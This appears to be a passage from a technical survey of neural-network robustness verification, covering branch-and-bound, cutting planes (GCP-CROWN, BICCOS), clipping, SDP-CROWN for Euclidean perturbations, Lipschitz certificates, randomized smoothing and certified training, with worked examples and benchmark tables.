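In the worked network, splitting on x gives the exact radius. If the verifier instead splits on the first neuron and keeps the second neuron's original limits, the bound stays at 0.675 − 0.75ε in both cases, even with the best multipliers. This split doubles the number of cases without improving the bound because the relaxed solution was at x = −0.5, where the first neuron's relaxed output was already correct and all the error came from the second neuron.

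BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses those estimates only to shortlist neurons. It then runs bound propagation on the two cases that each candidate split would create, and picks the split with the largest actual improvement.

The table lists both rules with β-CROWN's bounds. On the Base network, FSB cut the average number of cases by 59% and the average time by 48%. On the Deep network, it cut the number of cases from 205 to 41 but saved only 0.4 seconds, presumably because work other than splitting took most of the time.

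A third approach trains a graph neural network to choose which neuron to split. *Beta-CROWN* lists results for one such verifier, which still bounded each case with a linear program. On the Deep network, it needed an average of 132 cases and had a 4% timeout rate, compared with 401 cases and 39% for BaBSR. A poor choice of neuron slows the verifier but can't make a proof wrong, because the two cases always cover the whole problem.

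### Adding cutting planes to the backward pass

Splitting removes the error from one neuron at a time. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that can remove an error involving several neurons without creating new cases. The joint constraint that gave the worked network its exact radius is an example. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, it says

h₂ ≤ h₁·ε/(ε + 0.5)

Bound propagation could not use such constraints in general until Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, introduced GCP-CROWN. The method gives each cut a multiplier of its own, as β-CROWN does for each split. For the worked network, with multiplier λ ≥ 0, the margin satisfies

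g(x) ≥ 0.3 + h₁ − 1.5h₂ + λ[h₂ − h₁·ε/(ε + 0.5)]

because the expression in brackets is never positive in the real network. Choosing λ = 1.5 makes h₂ disappear, along with the loose upper line that caused the trouble. What remains is 0.3 + h₁(1 − ε)/(1 + 2ε), and an ordinary backward pass on that expression certifies every radius below 1.6 without a split.

GCP-CROWN accepts cuts that combine the pre-activations and outputs of neurons in any layers. Exact solvers based on mixed-integer programming (MIP), where some variables must be whole numbers, give each unstable neuron a variable z that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Cuts may also include z. A valid cut holds for every true on-off pattern but excludes some of the fractional values of z that a linear relaxation would allow. A split is a special case of a cut that restricts a single pre-activation.

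Zhang and colleagues' verifier gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver, with the solver's own splitting switched off so that it only searches for cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU and picks up new cuts as they arrive. The solver derives the cuts for the original problem, so they remain valid in every case that branch and bound creates. Branch and bound takes the easiest cases first, which leaves the harder ones until more cuts are available.

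On the same 300 properties used to test β-CROWN, this verifier had no timeouts and averaged less than five seconds on each network. Average times fell from β-CROWN's 118 seconds to 4.1 on Base and from 78 to 3.0 on Wide. The β-CROWN times are those published in 2021, so hardware may account for part of the difference. But hardware wouldn't explain the drop in the number of cases, from 208,018 to 2,581 on Base and from 116,913 to 2,095 on Wide. On Deep, where β-CROWN had needed only 41 cases, the number rose to 111.

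The gain was similar on oval21, a harder set of 30 problems from the 2021 competition. The best competitors had verified 11, and GCP-CROWN verified 23 according to the paper's results table, or 22 according to its text. Attacks had already found counterexamples to three of the 30.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the cuts on the 39 oval21 properties that α-CROWN could not settle without splitting. Before any split, the cuts raised the average bound on these properties by 0.51, from −2.54, and proved four of them. The other 35 still needed splits but started from tighter bounds. More than 99% of the solver's 65,647 cuts linked neurons in different layers, so kPoly's single-layer constraints could not have expressed them.

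### Cuts from branches already proved

The MIP solver becomes the bottleneck on larger networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that CPLEX could not solve even the first linear relaxation within 200 seconds for networks that classify images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, some with more than 30 million parameters. It therefore produced no cuts. Their method, BICCOS, instead obtains cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

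Suppose the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Then any adversarial example must have at least one of them on:

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

Both neurons may still be off together at some inputs, but the margin is positive there, so the cut lets the verifier skip those inputs.

This cut is useless in the tree that produced it because every remaining case already satisfies it. If the first split was on neuron 1, the cases on the other side have z₁ = 1, and the remaining cases on the same side have z₃ = 1. BICCOS has two ways to address this.

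BICCOS can strengthen a cut by shortening it. A proved case may include splits that the proof did not need. BICCOS keeps the splits whose multipliers are positive, removes the half of the others that had improved the bound least, and then bounds the case again. If the proof still succeeds, the shorter list of splits gives a stronger cut. For example, if neuron 3 being off is enough for the proof, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1. This fixes neuron 3 on for the rest of the search, including in cases that had not yet split it.

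The second is to grow several shallow trees before the main search, each starting with different splits. A cut from one tree can help in another, where the same neurons are still unsplit. After a few rounds, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often. It also explores cases near the root first, since those involve fewer splits and give shorter cuts.

On a benchmark of 200 CIFAR-100 problems, BICCOS verified 125, compared with 119 for both β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. On Tiny ImageNet it verified 140, compared with 135 and 134. The gain was larger on CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. Certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 54.5% with BICCOS, compared with 47.5% with β-CROWN and 49% with GCP-CROWN. At most 65% of the images could be robust, because attacks had broken the rest. On an MNIST network, the basic version of BICCOS certified every image that the attack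 had failed to break, or 76.5% of all images.

The effect on the number of cases was less consistent. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average fell from 63,810 with β-CROWN to 28,559 with GCP-CROWN and 9,903 with the default version of BICCOS, which can also use the solver's cuts. On another, it rose from 1,566 with β-CROWN to 10,060 with BICCOS. Each method's average appears to cover only the problems it verified. BICCOS verified 56% of the images on the second network and β-CROWN 51%, so the extra, harder problems may have raised BICCOS's average.

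Finding the cuts also takes time. Zhou and colleagues measured an overhead of 2 to 10 seconds for the shallow trees and 3 to 20 seconds for shortening cuts on hard problems. This overhead is not worthwhile for problems that β-CROWN can settle in a second or two.

Later methods have added to earlier ones rather than replacing them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an α,β-CROWN that still combines β-CROWN's splits with cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and adds a MIP solver for smaller networks.

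### Shrinking the input and neuron ranges

Splits and cuts tighten the final bound, but they don't automatically update the limits l and u of the other neurons. Recomputing those limits in every case would take too long, so implementations usually compute them once, at the root, and keep them throughout the search. In the worked network, splitting on the first neuron gained nothing because the second neuron kept its limits of −ε and ε. In the case x + 0.5 ≥ 0, x is at least −0.5, so the second neuron's limits can be tightened to −0.5 and ε. Its upper line then becomes ε(x + 0.5)/(ε + 0.5), and the margin's lower bound is 0.3 at x = −0.5 and 0.8 − 0.5ε at x = ε. In the other case, x is at most −0.5, so the second neuron is off and the margin is 0.3. With the updated limits, splitting on the first neuron also certifies the full radius of 1.6.

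*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced ways to make such updates quickly enough to use during the search. The method first turns each split into a linear constraint on the input. A hidden neuron's pre-activation is generally not a linear function of the input, but bound propagation has already produced an upper bound on it that is. If the case requires the pre-activation to be at least zero, that upper bound must be at least zero too.

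Suppose the inputs p and q each lie between −1 and 1, and a split implies p + q ≥ 1. Since q is at most 1, p must be at least 0, and likewise q must be at least 0. "Relaxed clipping" uses a short formula for each coordinate to shrink the box of possible inputs like this. It then recomputes every neuron's limits over the smaller box from stored linear functions. In one example with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full round of bound propagation.

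The smaller box still contains points that violate the constraint, such as p = q = 0. "Complete clipping" excludes these by minimising each chosen neuron's pre-activation subject to the constraint. For example, a neuron with pre-activation p + 2q − 0.5 has a lower limit of −3.5 over the original box and −0.5 over the clipped box, so it is unstable in both. Under the constraint p + q ≥ 1, the minimum is 0.5, at p = 1 and q = 0, so the neuron is always on and no longer needs relaxing.

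To find this minimum, complete clipping adds a single multiplier β ≥ 0 for the constraint:

minimum = max over β ≥ 0 of [ β − 0.5 − |1 − β| − |2 − β| ]

The expression in brackets is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, so the verifier only has to find the corner where the expression stops rising. Here that corner is β = 2, which gives 0.5. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A GPU can do this for many neurons and cases in parallel. In Zhou and colleagues' test, one round took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations.

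A failed proof can also supply a constraint, which clipping uses to shrink the region left to check. At ε = 1, CROWN's lower bound for the worked network is 0.05 + 0.25x, which is negative at x = −1, so the proof fails. But the bound is positive wherever x is above −0.2, so only the interval from −1 to −0.2 still needs checking. The second neuron is off on that interval, and a second CROWN pass there gives a lower bound of 0.3, which certifies the whole ball without a split.

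Zhou and colleagues tested this use of the output bound on benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. The table gives the total number of cases and total time for verified problems.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
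| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

On the controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each case took much longer to process. On the computer-systems networks, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three.

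Complete clipping was worth the computation it required on the hardest control problems. One task was to prove the stability of a controller for a simulated drone over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours, and complete clipping took 22. On a version with an even larger range of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

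For image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, Zhou and colleagues added clipping to both β-CROWN and BICCOS and ran all four versions on the same hardware. The table gives the number of problems verified, and its last row gives the most that any verifier could prove.

| Method | oval22 | CIFAR-10 ResNets | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 60 | 119 | 135 |
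| BICCOS | 25 | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

BICCOS scored slightly lower here than in its own paper, with 121 CIFAR-100 problems instead of 125, so differences of a few problems may depend on hardware and settings. Clipping helped both methods on all four benchmarks. Clipping alone helped β-CROWN more than BICCOS's cuts did on CIFAR-100, but the cuts helped more on the smaller oval22 networks. With clipping and cuts together, 37 of the 168 CIFAR-100 problems had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

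## Why are bounds for Euclidean perturbations harder to tighten?

Nearly all the results so far concern ℓ∞ balls, where every pixel can change independently. The same verifiers do much worse against Euclidean (ℓ2) perturbations. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. The ℓ2 radius was 8/255, which allows one colour value to change by 8 grey levels, or 64 values to change by one level each. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images, β-CROWN 5% and BICCOS 6%, although PGD attacks failed on 72.5%. A far simpler method, which multiplies one number per layer, certified 47.5% in about a second.

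### A ball inside a box

CROWN's bounds become loose when it draws lines around each neuron. Those lines depend only on the neuron's own limits, l and u, so together they have to hold for every combination of values within the limits, and these combinations fill a box. If the pre-activations of n neurons actually fill a ball of radius ρ, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 neurons. CROWN's final step adds no looseness, because it minimises a linear function over the ε-ball with a closed formula that is exact for ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞.

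Two neurons are enough to show the effect. Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on

−ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂)

where the point (y₁, y₂) can be anywhere in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Each neuron's limits are −1 and 1, so each upper line is (y + 1)/2 and CROWN's bound is −(y₁ + y₂)/2 − 1. Its lowest value on the disc is −1.71, while the true minimum is −1.41.

The bound equals the true function only at the four corners of the box, such as (1, 1), all of which lie outside the disc. Since ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2, the constant only has to be large enough to offset (|y₁| + |y₂|)/2, which reaches 1 at the corners but never exceeds 0.71 in the disc. Replacing the constant −1 with −0.71 gives a valid bound whose minimum is exactly −1.41. For n neurons of this kind, the size of the constant shrinks from n/2 to √n/2.

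Chiu and colleagues call this error geometric loss in their 2026 paper. α-CROWN can't remove it here, because both neurons use upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. Splitting a neuron does remove the error for that neuron, but at larger radii the verifier runs out of time before it has split enough of them.

### Semidefinite relaxations and their cost

A relaxation can capture how neurons vary together by keeping track of products of their values. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) set out such a method in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. The output h of a ReLU with pre-activation y is the only number that satisfies

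h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h(h − y) = 0

We can stack 1, the inputs and all the neuron outputs into one vector v. The matrix P = vvᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in v. All three conditions are then linear in the entries of P.

Matrices of the form vvᵀ don't form a convex set, so the relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀPa is at least zero for every vector a. Every vvᵀ meets this condition, because aᵀvvᵀa is the square of a·v. The condition applies to the whole matrix, so it excludes some combinations of outputs that separate triangles would allow.

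Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the sum ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q), which also appeared in DeepPoly's small example. For p and q between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 2, the triangle relaxation gives 3, and the semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The triangle relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but the semidefinite relaxation gains an advantage from the links between neurons, and this advantage grows with the number of neurons. For a layer with n inputs, n neurons and random weights of ±1, they prove that the triangle relaxation's bound on the sum of outputs is at least n²/2, while the semidefinite bound almost always grows no faster than n√n.

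The semidefinite relaxation was tested on a four-layer MNIST network trained on PGD adversarial examples, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Using the same IBP bounds for the hidden layers, the linear program certified none of 1,000 images and the semidefinite program certified 82%. PGD attacks failed on 91%. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that standard semidefinite solvers need time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴, where n is the number of activations. They estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Their own solver works on the dual problem and needs memory proportional only to n. On a convolutional MNIST network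 trained on adversarial examples, it certified 87.8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, compared with 0.4% for the linear program. But it could take three hours per image, and its bounds became looser on larger networks.

In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) instead reduced the number of variables by replacing the n-by-n matrix with an n-by-r one, where r was at most 10. On an adversarially trained network with ℓ2 perturbations, methods based on linear programs certified 20.9% of images, α,β-CROWN certified 67.2%, and the low-rank method certified 76.2%. The network still classified 77.4% correctly under PGD attack, so the semidefinite approach can close most of the ℓ2 gap when it is computationally feasible. In later tests by Chiu and colleagues, the low-rank method took about 18 minutes per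 image on the smallest of nine networks and was too slow for the other eight.

### One extra multiplier per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's backward pass and α-CROWN's slopes, and changes only the constant. Suppose the pre-activations y of a layer lie within distance ρ of a centre ŷ. The backward pass has reached the sum of cᵢ·ReLU(yᵢ) over the layer's neurons, and the usual lines turn it into a sum of gᵢ·yᵢ plus a constant. SDP-CROWN uses this bound instead:

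Σ cᵢ·ReLU(yᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢ·yᵢ − ½[ λ(ρ² − ‖ŷ‖₂²) + (1/λ)·Σ φᵢ² ]

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λŷᵢ, gᵢ + λŷᵢ, 0)

The bound holds for every λ > 0. Chiu and colleagues derive it from a semidefinite relaxation, but a shorter argument gives the same formula. Inside the ball, ‖y − ŷ‖₂² − ρ² is never positive, so adding λ/2 times that expression to the function cannot raise its value. β-CROWN's multipliers have the same effect for a split. The squared distance is a sum with one term per neuron, so the minimum over each neuron has a simple formula, and adding these minima gives the constant above.

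In the two-neuron example, each c is −1, each g is −½, the centre is zero and ρ is 1. The constant is −½(λ + 1/(2λ)), which is highest at λ = 0.71, where it equals −0.71, the exact value found earlier. Chiu and colleagues prove that whenever the centre is zero, the best λ gives the best possible constant for the chosen slopes, and that this constant can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude than the one from the box.

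Each layer has only one λ, which gradient ascent adjusts along with the slopes. The verifier also computes ρ for every hidden layer from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so an input change of size ε moves a layer's pre-activations by at most ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer.

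For the whole network, this product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. The balls stay small and the new constant is much better than the old one if the product stays near 1, but if it reaches the hundreds, the balls become so large that they add almost no information to l and u.

Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their test networks with a penalty on the spectral norms. On the 65,000-neuron network from the start of this section, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images at 73 seconds per image, while BICCOS certified 6% at 282 seconds per image. The clearest exception was a small fully connected MNIST network, where GCP-CROWN certified 41% and SDP-CROWN 32.5%. Branch and bound could make up for looser bounds on this network because it had fewer neurons to split.

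### Keeping the image of the ball

A weight matrix seldom turns a ball into another ball. In an example from Chiu and colleagues, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) maps a disc of radius 1 to a tilted ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc containing this ellipse has radius 1.62, so it is 2.6 times as wide as the ellipse in the narrow direction. An extension of SDP-CROWN replaces the ball with an ellipsoid, but its axes must line up with the coordinates, so it can't be tilted to match the ellipse.

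SDP-CROWN has another weakness, which the 2026 paper calls functional loss. It takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which chooses them for a box. Over a smaller region, a line with one of those slopes may still touch the function, so the verifier can't shift it any closer, even though a line with a different slope would give a better bound.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, addresses both problems. It allows the slopes to take any value and requires the pre-activations to have the form Wx + b for some x in a region that encloses the previous layer's outputs. In the first layer, that region is the ε-ball itself, so this form describes the possible pre-activations exactly. In later layers, the only geometric error comes from enclosing the previous layer's outputs.

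The new constraint gives each neuron its own multiplier, and the proof then needs a number σ at least as large as every eigenvalue of the matrix

M = D·Wᵀ·Λ·W·D

where Λ holds the multipliers on its diagonal and D holds the half-axes of the region around the previous layer. A larger σ gives a weaker bound. Imposing the eigenvalue condition exactly would mean solving a large semidefinite program at every step. The original SDP-CROWN avoids this by setting σ to the square of the largest stretch times the largest multiplier, which discards all information about direction.

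The new method uses diagonal dominance instead. For every row i, it requires

σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σ (tⱼ/tᵢ)·|Mᵢⱼ|, summed over j ≠ i

where the t's are positive scaling factors. A classical result, Gershgorin's theorem, guarantees that no eigenvalue exceeds such a σ. In the example, with all multipliers and half-axes equal to 1, M has rows (2.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and its largest eigenvalue is 2.62. With equal scaling factors the two rows require σ to be at least 3 and 1, so σ is 3. Setting t₂/t₁ to 0.236 brings both requirements to 2.62, so nothing is lost. In larger matrices some looseness can remain, and gradient ascent searches for good scaling factors along with the other variables.

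This method suits convolutional layers well because the entry of M for two inputs can be nonzero only if both fall within the same filter window. With 4-by-4 filters, each position has nonzero entries for at most a 7-by-7 neighbourhood, and the GPU code computes only those entries.

### Results on one architecture trained in two ways

The table compares verifiers on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, two convolutional and two fully connected layers. CNN-A-Adv4 was trained adversarially without a Lipschitz penalty, and the product of its spectral norms is about 446. The version retrained with the penalty has a product of 0.99. The ℓ2 radius is 32/255 for the first network and 24/255 for the second. Each cell gives the certified accuracy and the average time per image, but times for the Lipschitz product are totals. Methods that split had a 150-second limit.

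| Method | CNN-A-Adv4 | Retrained with Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz product alone | 0%, 0.4 s | 39%, 0.2 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.5%, 2.5 s | 7.5%, 2.2 s |
| β-CROWN | 12.5%, 118 s | 20%, 97 s |
| BICCOS | 13.5%, 116 s | 20%, 98 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 14.5%, 7 s | 49%, 5 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 37.5%, 21 s | 51.5%, 3 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN with splitting | 42%, 43 s | 54%, 9 s |
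| Survived PGD | 53% | 55.5% |

On the retrained network, the original SDP-CROWN was already within 6.5 percentage points of the PGD upper bound, so the new method could gain little. On CNN-A-Adv4, SDP-CROWN did only slightly better than BICCOS but took a fraction of the time. Adding the affine image and the free slopes then raised certified accuracy by 23 percentage points without any splitting. Splitting added another 4.5 points, leaving 11% of the images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

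The pattern was similar on the other four networks without a Lipschitz penalty. The largest gain was on an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, at radius 0.25. SDP-CROWN certified 33% there, the new method 90.5%, and the new method with splitting 96.5%, out of a possible 98.5%. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, SDP-CROWN certified 9%, BICCOS 13.5%, and the new method with splitting 49%, out of a possible 63.5%.

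Chiu and colleagues also tested the changes by adding them one at a time. On networks without the penalty, freeing the slopes improved the bound, the affine image improved it further, and optimising the scaling factors gave the best result. In these tests they applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer, where it is exact. All five networks have only four layers, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in deeper networks, where most of the geometric loss may arise after the first layer. The method currently handles only ReLU networks.

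### Building the guarantee into the network

A Lipschitz constant can also provide a certificate without any relaxation. If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, then

certified radius = smallest margin / (√2·L)

The factor √2 appears because a margin is the difference between two scores. When the vector of scores moves a distance s, one score can fall by s/√2 while the other rises by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2·s. An image whose smallest margin is 0.8 has a certified radius of 0.57 if L is 1, but 0.0013 if the only available bound on L is 446.

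Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so this approach uses the product of the layers' constants. The product is often a large overestimate, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. Designers can reduce this problem by making every layer orthogonal, so that it preserves the length of every vector and has a constant of exactly 1. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* with weight matrices of the form

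W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part alone, so it preserves the vector's length. Training can adjust V freely as long as its columns stay linearly independent. Some earlier constructions approximated an orthogonal matrix step by step, and Lai and colleagues point out that an inexact result can break the bound the certificate depends on.

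This certificate is deterministic, like CROWN's, and takes only one run of the network. But L has to hold for every input, while the bounds from CROWN and its successors have to hold only in the ball around one image. That is why SDP-CROWN certified more images than the Lipschitz product on all nine retrained networks, even though their training had kept the product small.

### Certifying a vote over noisy inputs

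Randomized smoothing puts no constraint on the weights, but it certifies a different classifier from the original network. This smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. Moving the input a short distance hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the probability of each answer can't change much either.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation s in every coordinate and the leading class wins with probability p, where p is above one half. The leading class then stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

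s·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, which makes this a natural method for Euclidean balls.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. If the network gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for s = 0.5 is 1.23. If it gives the same answer for 10,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.60. Lai and colleagues say that smoothing scales well but that sampling makes each prediction require much more computation.

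At 99.9% confidence, the procedure may still report too large a radius up to one time in a thousand, a sampling risk that CROWN certificates don't carry. The smoothed radius also doesn't apply to the original network, which may change its answer after a much smaller perturbation. Dathathri and colleagues didn't use smoothing for this reason, because they wanted to verify networks as others had trained them. However, smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it can run regardless of depth, activation function or the number of unstable neurons.

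## How does training change what can be certified?

SDP-CROWN did best on networks that its developers had retrained to keep the spectral norms small. For ℓ∞ balls, the effect of training can be just as large. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 on PGD adversarial examples at ε = 2/255. Its standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) was 88.7%, but α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove any of the first ten test images robust. They trained a second network with the same architecture, using a loss that included an IBP bound. Its standard accuracy was 79.2%, but its certified accuracy was 65.1%.

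### Large weights and unstable neurons

Ordinary training adjusts a network to give the right class a high score on the training images. It does little to prevent large weights or near-zero pre-activations, both of which make verification harder.

In IBP, if a layer's input intervals all have the same width, each neuron multiplies that width by the sum of its absolute weights. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured this factor at between 10 and 100 for most layers. At a factor of 10, three layers increase a half-width of 2/255, or about 0.008, to nearly 8. Even if the two ReLU layers in between each halve the intervals, the result is about 2.

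CROWN's bounds usually grow more slowly, but large weights also make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds error that later weights can magnify. Müller and colleagues found few unstable neurons in networks trained for certification.

### Training on a bound

If an input has margins m₁, m₂ and so on, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

L = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

This is small when every margin is large. To make a network robust, training should minimise L*, the highest loss anywhere in the ε-ball, but computing L* is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at a point x_adv found by an attack, which can't be higher than L*. Certified training puts proven lower bounds on the margins into the formula, which gives a loss L_ver that can't be lower than L*:

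L(x_adv) ≤ L* ≤ L_ver

In the worked network at ε = 0.4, PGD finds the true minimum margin, 0.4, so both L(x_adv) and L* are 0.51. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.2, which makes L_ver 0.80.

IBP training, the method of Gowal and colleagues, minimises L_ver with IBP's bounds. To see how it changes a network, replace the second neuron's coefficient of 1.5 in the worked network with an adjustable weight b:

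g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − b·ReLU(x)

For ε up to 0.5, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.8 − (1 + b)ε, so training raises the bound by reducing b. Once b reaches 1, the true margin is at least 0.3 for every x, and the network is robust at any radius. But IBP still certifies only a radius of 0.4, and at ε = 0.5 its bound is positive only when b is below 0.6. Training therefore keeps shrinking the weight b after the network is already robust. In a real network, such a weight might help to tell two classes apart. This over-regularisation is one reason certified training lowers standard accuracy.

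IBP bounds are extremely loose on an untrained network, so training starts with a radius of zero and gradually raises it to the target. According to *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), early methods also moved gradually from the ordinary loss to a mixture of the ordinary loss and L_ver, or to L_ver alone. In 2021, Shi and colleagues dropped the gradual change of loss and shortened training with better initial weights, extra regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

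Early in training, CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden layers with IBP, then uses a single CROWN pass to bound the margins more tightly than IBP alone would. As the radius grows, it can gradually replace these margin bounds with plain IBP bounds, until it uses only IBP by the end of training.

### Why do looser bounds train better networks?

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds led to worse training, even though they bring L_ver closer to L*. They trained the same convolutional network with each of five relaxations and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and, for a larger network, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The tightness score summarises how many images each relaxation certifies on an ordinarily trained MNIST network over a range of radii.

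| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

hBox makes a backward pass but gives each unstable neuron a plain interval. Its bounds are provably tighter than IBP's on every network, so it can certify any image that IBP can. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore give at least as high a certified accuracy as training with IBP. The lower scores from hBox training must come from the difficulty of the optimisation.

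Jovanović and colleagues attribute that difficulty to two properties of the loss. One is continuity, which fails because CROWN's area rule switches the slope of the lower line from 0 to 1 when a neuron's limits satisfy u = |l|. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. If w is slightly below zero, CROWN uses slope 0 and its lower bound on the output is 1. If w is slightly above zero, it uses slope 1 and the bound is w, which is almost zero. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump, so a training step can cross it and make the loss much worse.

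The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If training moves the first-layer weights along a straight line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and Fast-Lin have the fraction u/(u − l) in every unstable neuron's upper line, and later layers multiply these fractions together. Their bounds therefore become ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

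Jovanović and colleagues found that discontinuity can ruin training even when tightness hardly changes. They loosened IBP by widening each neuron's limits before every ReLU. In several versions, the added width jumped as the weights changed. These versions were about equally tight but differed in how often the jumps occurred. At one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST averaged 81.8% with the fewest jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. At a looser setting, it fell from 78.3% to 11.3%, which is about the score for labelling every digit a one.

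Relaxations are hard to correct because improving one property often harms another. Holding CROWN's slope at 1, for example, removes the switch between slopes but creates a new jump at u = 0. None of the modified relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues tried trained better networks than IBP, though they acknowledge that the full CROWN-IBP procedure, which moves from one bound to the other during training, often does. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss instead of changing the relaxation.

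### Small boxes and mixed losses

Recent methods keep IBP but reduce its influence on the loss. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ε-ball:

1. Run PGD to find a point with a high loss.
2. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and set the half-width of the small box to λε.
3. Move the centre of the box from the PGD point just far enough inwards for the whole box to fit in the ε-ball.
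4. Compute IBP bounds over this box and use them in the loss.

In the worked network at ε = 0.4, PGD reaches x = −0.4. With λ = 0.1, the box runs from −0.4 to −0.32. The second neuron is off throughout the box, and IBP's lower bound on the margin equals the true minimum, 0.4. Over the full ball, IBP's lower bound was −0.2.

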